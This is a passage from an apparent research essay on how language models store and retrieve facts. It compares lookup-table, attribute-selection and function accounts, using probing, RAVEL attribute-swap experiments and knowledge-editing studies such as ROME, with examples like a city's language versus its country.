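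But this is a correlation across only 16 relations, and relations with many links may be vaguer. Popovič and Färber say they can't separate these explanations. Typical vocabulary seems to be a minor factor, since only 5 to 8% of the probes' errors closely followed the words that usually go with the relation they wrongly chose.

Relations also differed in how many heads their probes relied on, and the probes that relied on fewer heads were more precise. This measure describes only the probes, and the model could be using other heads to answer the question, so the result does not establish that some relations have dedicated heads.

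### Changing a city's language but not its country

If a model stores two attributes of a subject separately, it should be possible to change one without changing the other. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for testing this. It covers five kinds of subject, one of which is cities. For each of 3,552 cities, it lists the country, language, continent, time zone, latitude and longitude.

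The method is a selective form of activation patching. Suppose we have found the directions in a city's hidden state that encode its continent. We copy the components along those directions from Tokyo's hidden state in "Tokyo is a large city" into Paris's hidden state in "Paris is in the continent of". The model should now answer "Asia". If we make the same change in "People in Paris speak", the answer should remain "French". The cause score is the share of cases in which the targeted attribute changes as intended, and the isolation score is the share in which the other attributes stay the same. The overall score is the average of these two scores.

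The best method that Huang and colleagues tried on Llama 2 7B searches for directions that do well on both scores at once. Its overall score was 60% on new subjects and 66% on new prompts, but a method that did nothing would score 50%. As *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) explains, changing an attribute that the prompt isn't asking about is supposed to have no effect on the answer, so a method that did nothing would have perfect isolation. Sparse autoencoders, which break a state down into many features without being told what to look for, scored only 47 to 49%.

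For the French case, the results for particular pairs of attributes matter more than the averages. The best method could separate a city's language from its continent but not from its country, and the four other methods that used labelled examples also had trouble separating language from country. Directions found for either of these two attributes also changed the other.

One explanation is that the state at "Paris" has a general French component, like the one the entity lens found for people, which contributes to both "France" and "French". Another is that the model works out the language from the country. Changing the country to Japan would then also change the language to Japanese, and a search for language directions would find the country directions because nothing else in the state controls the language. In either case, the model would have no separate entry for the language at that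 token. Huang and colleagues changed only the state at the last token of the city's name, so the model could also hold the language elsewhere.

Later methods have done better on average. *HyperDAS* (2025) beat the best method from 2024 on cities in every layer of Llama 3 8B, and the directions it learned for different attributes formed separate clusters. The separation is encouraging, but directions can differ and still overlap enough for a change in the country to affect the language. *AdaptiveK* (2025), which uses a type of sparse autoencoder, illustrates its goal with an edit that makes the model place Paris in Japan but still give its language as French. The method had an isolation score of 0.65, where 1 would mean that other attributes never change. That score is an average and does not show how often this particular edit succeeds.

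Averages can also hide differences between cities. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) propose sorting inputs into groups within which nearly every swap has the expected effect. In a logic task, swaps along one set of directions worked 78% of the time. They were reliable within each of two groups of inputs and failed mainly between the groups. The paper also applies the method to RAVEL. For cities, it could show whether language and country are inseparable in all cases or only where one national language predominates.

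Cities in Switzerland and Canada could help test whether a model represents language separately from country. Geneva and Zurich are in the same country but have different main languages, as do Montreal and Toronto. If a model answers "French" for Geneva and "German" for Zurich, it can't be deriving the language from the country alone. Researchers could find the directions that distinguish such cities and then use them to copy Tokyo's language into Paris. If the model then answered that people in Paris speak Japanese but still placed the city in France, language would have its own directions in the city's state. Those directions would be hard to find in data where cities with different languages are nearly always in different countries.

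## Does a model store answers or operations?

It is tempting to argue from the two France questions to a conclusion about how a model stores facts:

1. If a model stored only answers, two questions with the same answer would produce the same hidden state.
2. The questions about France's language and nationality have the same answer word but produce different hidden states.
3. So the model does not store only answers.
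4. So it stores operations, such as "find the language of this country".

The second premise is almost trivially true, because different prompts nearly always produce different states. It holds even if the difference doesn't generalize to other countries or affect the answer. The difference may also be small in later layers, where the states for questions with the same answer are close together.

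The first premise is false because a model that stored only answers would still have to work out which one to return, and its states would reflect the question while it did so. The last step also fails, because a model that stores more than answers might store complete facts, each with its question attached, and no general procedure for finding a country's language.

### A lookup table keeps its questions apart

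In a table with one row per fact, the keys (France, language) and (France, nationality) have separate rows, although both rows contain "French". A system that uses this table has to tell the two questions apart to find the right row.

Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, show how a transformer could contain such a table. The building block is an associative memory, which in its simplest form is one matrix:

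W = Σ u(answer) e(key)ᵀ, summed over all stored facts.

Multiplying W by the vector for a key gives the vector for the matching answer, plus some noise from the other facts. The noise stays small because random vectors with many coordinates are nearly at right angles to each other. Nichani and colleagues proved that the number of facts such a memory can hold grows roughly in proportion to its number of parameters.

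They then built a transformer with one layer. In one version, attention finds the subject and the relation in the prompt and adds their vectors, φ(subject) + φ(relation). The feed-forward layer uses this sum as the key and adds the answer, so the final state is approximately

h = φ(subject) + φ(relation) + φ(answer).

If we subtract the state for France's nationality question from the state for its language question, the subject and the answer cancel, leaving φ(language) − φ(nationality). This difference is the same for Japan and Germany, so a probe trained on France would also work on Japan. If we added the difference to the state for Brazil's nationality before the feed-forward layer, the key would change to the one for Brazil's language, and the table would return "Portuguese".

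A pure lookup table can pass all four tests described earlier: difference, readability, generalization and use. Patching a relation from one prompt into another, as Agarwal did, doesn't rule out a table either, as long as the table has a row for the receiving prompt's subject and the new relation.

### Three accounts of the same facts

The philosopher Gareth Evans discussed a similar problem in human language. He imagined a language of 100 sentences, each combining one of ten names with one of ten predicates. A speaker might know 100 separate sentence meanings, or 20 word meanings and a rule for combining them, and would understand the same sentences either way. According to Wright (1986), Evans held that which account is right depends on the causal structure of the physical states behind the speaker's abilities. A speaker who built meanings from words would lose ten sentences at once by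 forgetting one name, while a speaker who stored each sentence separately might lose only one.

Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, applies the philosopher Martin Davies's version of this idea to language models. Davies requires a common causal factor behind a pattern of inputs and outputs. Changing that factor should change every output in the pattern, whereas changing one memorized pair should affect only that pair. Budding's evidence comes from edits that make a model place the Eiffel Tower in another city. The edited models also give the new city when the question is reworded, so the different wordings seem to share a mechanism.

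That is good evidence that the model doesn't store a separate entry for every sentence. But it concerns several wordings of one fact, and a table with one row per fact would behave the same way. The shared factor would show that the model has an operation for languages only if it connected France's language with Brazil's.

At least three accounts are consistent with the France questions producing different states in the model. In the first, the model stores each complete fact as a separate entry. In the second, the subject's state contains many attributes, and the relation selects one. In the third, the relation is a reusable function that computes the answer from the subject, even if the subject's state did not already contain it.

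| | Table of complete facts | Selection from the subject's state | Relation as a function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the two France questions have different states? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does the state at "France" contain "French" before any question? | Not necessarily | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Can the model answer for a new subject? | Only by similarity to a known one | Yes, if the subject's state contains the attribute | Yes |
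| What is a typical error? | A missing or confused row | Another attribute of the same country | A rule applied to an exception |
| What happens if one fact changes? | One row changes | Other questions that use the same attribute may change | Changing the function affects many subjects |

Selection is itself an operation that works across subjects, so the second account includes both stored answers and something like a stored operation.

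### 2,000 entries or 210 parts

A model that has to know ten facts about each of 200 countries would need 200 × 10 = 2,000 entries to store the answers in a table. With one reusable part for each country and one for each relation, it would need only 200 + 10 = 210 parts. This seems a strong reason to expect a model to store operations.

The comparison is misleading because the parts are not equally large. If the ten answers for a country, such as its language, capital and currency, can't be worked out from anything else, the part for that country has to contain all ten. For 200 countries, that gives 2,000 stored answers again. If each answer is one of 64 equally likely options, it takes 6 bits to specify, so the facts require 12,000 bits in any format. Nichani and colleagues prove a lower bound of this kind, which also grows with the number of subjects times the number of relations.

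A model can save space only where facts are predictable. Suppose the language and the nationality share a word in 100 of 200 countries. At 6 bits per language, storing all the languages separately takes 200 × 6 = 1,200 bits. If the model already stores the nationalities, it could instead use one bit per country to mark whether the words match, and store only the 100 exceptions. That takes 200 + 600 = 800 bits, a third less. The saving is tiny for a model with billions of parameters, so we can't tell from counting bits alone which format training produces.

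### Putting the answers in the subject's vector

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) worked out the second account mathematically in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*. In their construction, each subject's vector contains a block of coordinates for every relation. France's language and nationality blocks would both contain "French". A small feed-forward network passes on the block that matches the relation in the prompt. Ravfogel and colleagues let all relations draw on the same pool of answers, so their theory covers matched pairs, whereas Nichani and colleagues assume that no two relations share an answer.

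With N subjects and R relations, the subjects' vectors need a length proportional to R × log N. The feed-forward network can also be small, though Ravfogel and colleagues point out that the total number of parameters is similar to that of a table. The facts are stored in the subjects' vectors rather than in the layers that process them.

To see whether training produces this arrangement, the researchers trained one-layer transformers on 4,096 subjects with random facts. They then froze the feed-forward layer, drew new random facts, and calculated new subject vectors that contained the new answers. Without further training, the models answered many of the new questions correctly. If the feed-forward layer had stored the old facts, the models should have scored at chance. Models trained with fixed random subject vectors, which forced them to store the facts elsewhere, did score at chance.

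This is the clearest evidence for distinguishing a selector from a table, because the researchers changed the facts and kept the operation. But it comes from small one-layer models, and the researchers had to supply suitable vectors for the new facts. In five larger pretrained models, they showed that linear probes could read many attributes from the subject's state, but not that the models select them from there. On a set of facts from Wikipedia and Wikidata, the probes were right in 53 to 55% of cases at the best layer, compared with 14 to 18% for always guessing the most common answer.

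In one small model whose vectors were too short to hold all the facts, 84% of the errors were correct answers to a different question about the same subject. The share was 39% in a model with fixed random vectors and similar accuracy, and it would be 0.4% if errors were random. Answering "Brazilian" to a question about Brazil's language is therefore more typical of selection, but a table can also produce this error because the keys for two questions about Brazil overlap, since both contain Brazil.

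### When adding up clues is not enough

Chughtai and colleagues found that Pythia-2.8B selects answers more loosely, by adding contributions from the subject and the relation. One attention head that responds to the subject extracts several facts about a country at once, including its currency and cities. When the researchers patched the heads that respond to the relation, performance did not fall on average, so those heads seem to ignore the subject. Preliminary results suggest that this is less true in larger models.

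Nichani and colleagues' second construction, which has no feed-forward layer, uses the same principle. The subject adds one point to each of its answers, and the relation adds one point to each answer it can have, so the correct answer gets two points. To make this work, Nichani and colleagues assume that each relation has its own set of answers, such as presidents for one and capitals for another.

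That assumption fails for matched pairs. The sum still gives the right language for Brazil, but for the nationality question "Brazilian" and "Portuguese" both get two points, because both are nationalities. The model could break the tie by giving Brazil's own adjective more weight, or by using the heads that respond to both subject and relation, which Chughtai and colleagues found to favor the correct attribute.

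If a model relies mainly on adding up such points, it should be more likely to answer "Portuguese" for Brazilian nationality or "Spanish" for Mexican nationality than "Arabic" for Egyptian nationality, since "Arabic" is not a nationality. Researchers could test for this pattern, which there is no particular reason to expect if the model uses a table with separate keys.

### Recall and guesswork

A correct answer may not come from a stored fact. A model might answer that the children's author Astrid Lindgren was born in Sweden because it has stored that fact, or because her name sounds Swedish. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,209 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly and that researchers have often used to study recall. It judged that the model likely relied on shortcuts, such as the form of a name, for 510 of them, and that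 365 were about subjects too obscure for the model to have memorized.

To separate the cases, the researchers gave GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models questions about people with computer-generated names. The models could not have memorized facts about these people, but they often gave the same answer across several wordings of a question. The researchers collected 8,414 such prompts for Llama 2 7B. They also collected prompts where the model seemed to recall a real fact and prompts where its answers were inconsistent.

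The models processed these cases differently. When the researchers corrupted the subject in the prompt and restored one component at a time, middle feed-forward layers were important for recalled facts, as in earlier work. Late feed-forward layers at the last position were critical for shortcuts and inconsistent guesses. Researchers who mix recalled and guessed nationalities in one experiment could therefore find two mechanisms and wrongly attribute them to a difference between relations.

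When a model answers confidently about an invented person, it may be computing the answer with a function, since it has no stored fact about that person. It could also be using an associative memory that returns the answer for a similar name. A stricter test would be to ask the model for the nationality of someone from an invented country, such as Velmoria. If the model answered "Velmorian", it could not have copied the word from a stored fact. If it also named the language as Velmorian, it would be using the country's adjective for both questions.

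Real models sometimes make this kind of mistake with real people. *Relation Also Knows* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which GPT-2 XL completes "Lionel Messi is a native speaker of" with "Argentine" instead of "Spanish". GPT-2 XL may have applied a rule that turns nationalities into languages, or it may have picked the wrong one of Messi's attributes. We cannot tell which from a single error in an old model with 1.5 billion parameters, but we could from a large collection of such errors. A rule should produce "Argentine" even for people the model knows little about, whereas a selection error requires the nationality to be in the person's state.

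### Changing one fact and checking another

Researchers test this more directly by editing a model's weights so that it gives a new answer to one question, then checking whether its other answers change. If the model stores a person's nationality and language separately, changing one should not affect the other, but if both depend on a shared attribute, both may change.

Researchers first have to decide which answers an edit should change. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) introduced a benchmark that lists, for each edited relation, the relations that depend on it. If an edit changes someone's mother, for example, their aunts and uncles should change too. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) makes a similar distinction for an edit to the US president. The first lady should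 change, but the country's capital, currency and language should not.

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, discuss an edit similar to the French case. They edited models to give Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship as Syria, then asked which language he speaks. They expected "Arabic", but the edited models tended to answer "Syria", repeating the new word instead of inferring a language from it. "Arabic" is also a debatable target, since acquiring a nationality does not change the languages a person speaks.

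Qin and colleagues report that direct edits usually succeed more than 90% of the time, but related facts change as intended in barely half of cases at best, even on the benchmark's simplest task. *Flex Tape Can't Fix That* (2024) measured unintended effects in GPT-J. Editing people's citizenship lowered the model's accuracy on their field of work from 18% to 8% with one method and to 13% with another, although a third method did no damage. Accuracy on gender stayed at 98% or higher, so the edits did not damage all facts about a person equally.

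The location of the edit has a large effect. Liu and colleagues compared their own method with ROME, which changes a feed-forward layer's weights to alter its output at the end of the subject's name. Their method makes the change at the last position instead. They counted another fact about the same subject as preserved if the model still ranked its original answer above the newly inserted one. The last column shows how often the model still gave the right answer when asked the same question about other subjects.

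| Model and place of edit | Edit succeeded | Other facts about the subject preserved | Other subjects answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, subject | 100% | 41% | 76% |
| GPT-2 XL, last position | 100% | 79% | 69% |
| GPT-J, subject | 100% | 49% | 79% |
| GPT-J, last position | 100% | 83% | 66% |
| Llama 2 7B, subject | 100% | 54% | 77% |
| Llama 2 7B, last position | 98% | 83% | 72% |

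Before the edits, the three models scored 79 to 84% in the last column. The method for the last position includes a constraint that protects other subjects, and without it the score fell to 35% in GPT-2 XL and 24% in GPT-J. So an edit at the subject tends to spread to other relations, while an unconstrained edit at the last position tends to spread to other subjects.

This pattern fits a model that keeps a subject's attributes in one place and selects among them in another, but half of it has a simpler explanation. In a prompt such as "Lionel Messi is a native speaker of", the relation words come after the name, so the state at the name can't contain them. An edit to that state therefore can't apply to only one relation. After ROME changed Messi's native language to Chinese, GPT-2 XL also gave his club as Shanghai Shenhua, a Chinese team, instead of FC Barcelona.

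Editing one entry in a table can also change others. If the vectors for subjects and relations have length 1 and are at right angles, the key for Brazil's language has an inner product of 2 with itself and 1 with the key for Brazil's nationality. The smallest change to W that shifts the output for Brazil's language by some amount will therefore shift the outputs for Brazil's nationality and Argentina's language by half as much. In the feed-forward version of the memory, Nichani and colleagues raise the overlap between keys to a higher power. With a power of five, the unintended shift falls from one half to 1/32, or about 3%. An edit that changes other answers is thus compatible with separate rows if their keys are similar.

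Edits that fail to spread are also hard to interpret, because the old fact may still be in the weights. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that a single mask, which switches off a small set of weights, reversed over 80% of the ROME edits used to find it and 70% of new ones, restoring the model's original answers. If an edit only stops the model from giving the old answer, its effect on related questions reveals more about the edit than about how the model first stored the facts.

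Qin and colleagues' measure of shared storage avoids part of this problem because researchers can calculate it before any edit. For two facts x and y, it compares the changes to the weights that would most increase the probability of each answer:

GradSim(x, y) = cos(∇P(answer x | question x), ∇P(answer y | question y)).

A value near 1 means that the same changes would strengthen both facts. The measure had a correlation of up to 0.85 with how well edits spread to related facts. In Baichuan, a model trained on Chinese and English, the values for the same fact in the two languages were mostly close to zero, and edits in one language rarely carried over to the other. The model therefore seems to store the fact separately for each language. However, a statement and its negation had very similar gradients, so the measure captures more than logical connections.

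Researchers could use matched pairs of questions, comparing the gradients for a country's language and nationality with those for its language and capital. Brazil and Egypt would be better test cases than France, where the language and nationality are both "French", because questions with the same output word have similar gradients near the output for that reason alone. Researchers should also edit each fact in turn and check whether the other changes. If changing a country's nationality changed its language but not the other way round, the model would probably be deriving the language from the nationality.

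### What "store" refers to

"Store" can refer to a model's weights or its hidden states. The weights hold what the model learned in training and are the same for every prompt, while the hidden states exist only as the model processes a particular text. Nearly all the evidence about the two France questions concerns hidden states, but the claim that a model stores operations is most naturally read as being about weights. The evidence doesn't settle that claim, because a model can keep the relation in its hidden states for ten layers and then combine it with the country to look up an answer stored in the weights.

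For weights, too, the distinction between answers and operations is less sharp than it sounds. The associative memory W is a sum with one term per fact, so it is a list of facts, but it is also an operation, because the model multiplies a vector by it. It is more useful to ask whether the facts share components, so that changing one component changes many answers in a regular way.

A model can look up stored attributes in one step and select among them in another. Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact Finding*, studied how Pythia-2.8B recalls which of three sports each of 1,500 athletes plays. The first two attention layers combine the parts of an athlete's name, and the next five feed-forward layers turn the name into a state from which a linear probe can read the sport. Attention heads in later layers then extract it. The researchers could not find meaningful structure inside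 the feed-forward layers and suspect that there is little to find beyond a lookup table. On this view, each table entry holds many attributes of a subject, and a separate mechanism selects among them. Rohweder and colleagues likewise argue that the associative and geometric theories can be compatible, because a lookup could add attributes to the subject's state before the relation is used to select from it.

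A model can use a single fact to answer several kinds of question. In *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* (2024), researchers identified the neurons most responsible for simple facts, then asked questions that combine two of them, such as who chairs the company that makes a certain car. Switching off the neurons for both facts made three models fail on 64 to 92% of the questions they had answered correctly, compared with 4 to 26% for random neurons. The models therefore rely heavily on the same neurons for combined questions as for simple ones. But when the models answered combined questions without writing out their reasoning, those neurons were less active than for simple questions. The researchers take this as a sign that models often use shortcuts instead of recalling each fact in turn.

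The mechanism could vary within one relation as well as between language and nationality. A model might form regular nationalities such as "Japanese" by a rule but store exceptions such as "Dutch". Japan and the Netherlands could then give different results in the same experiment, and an average over all countries would hide the difference.
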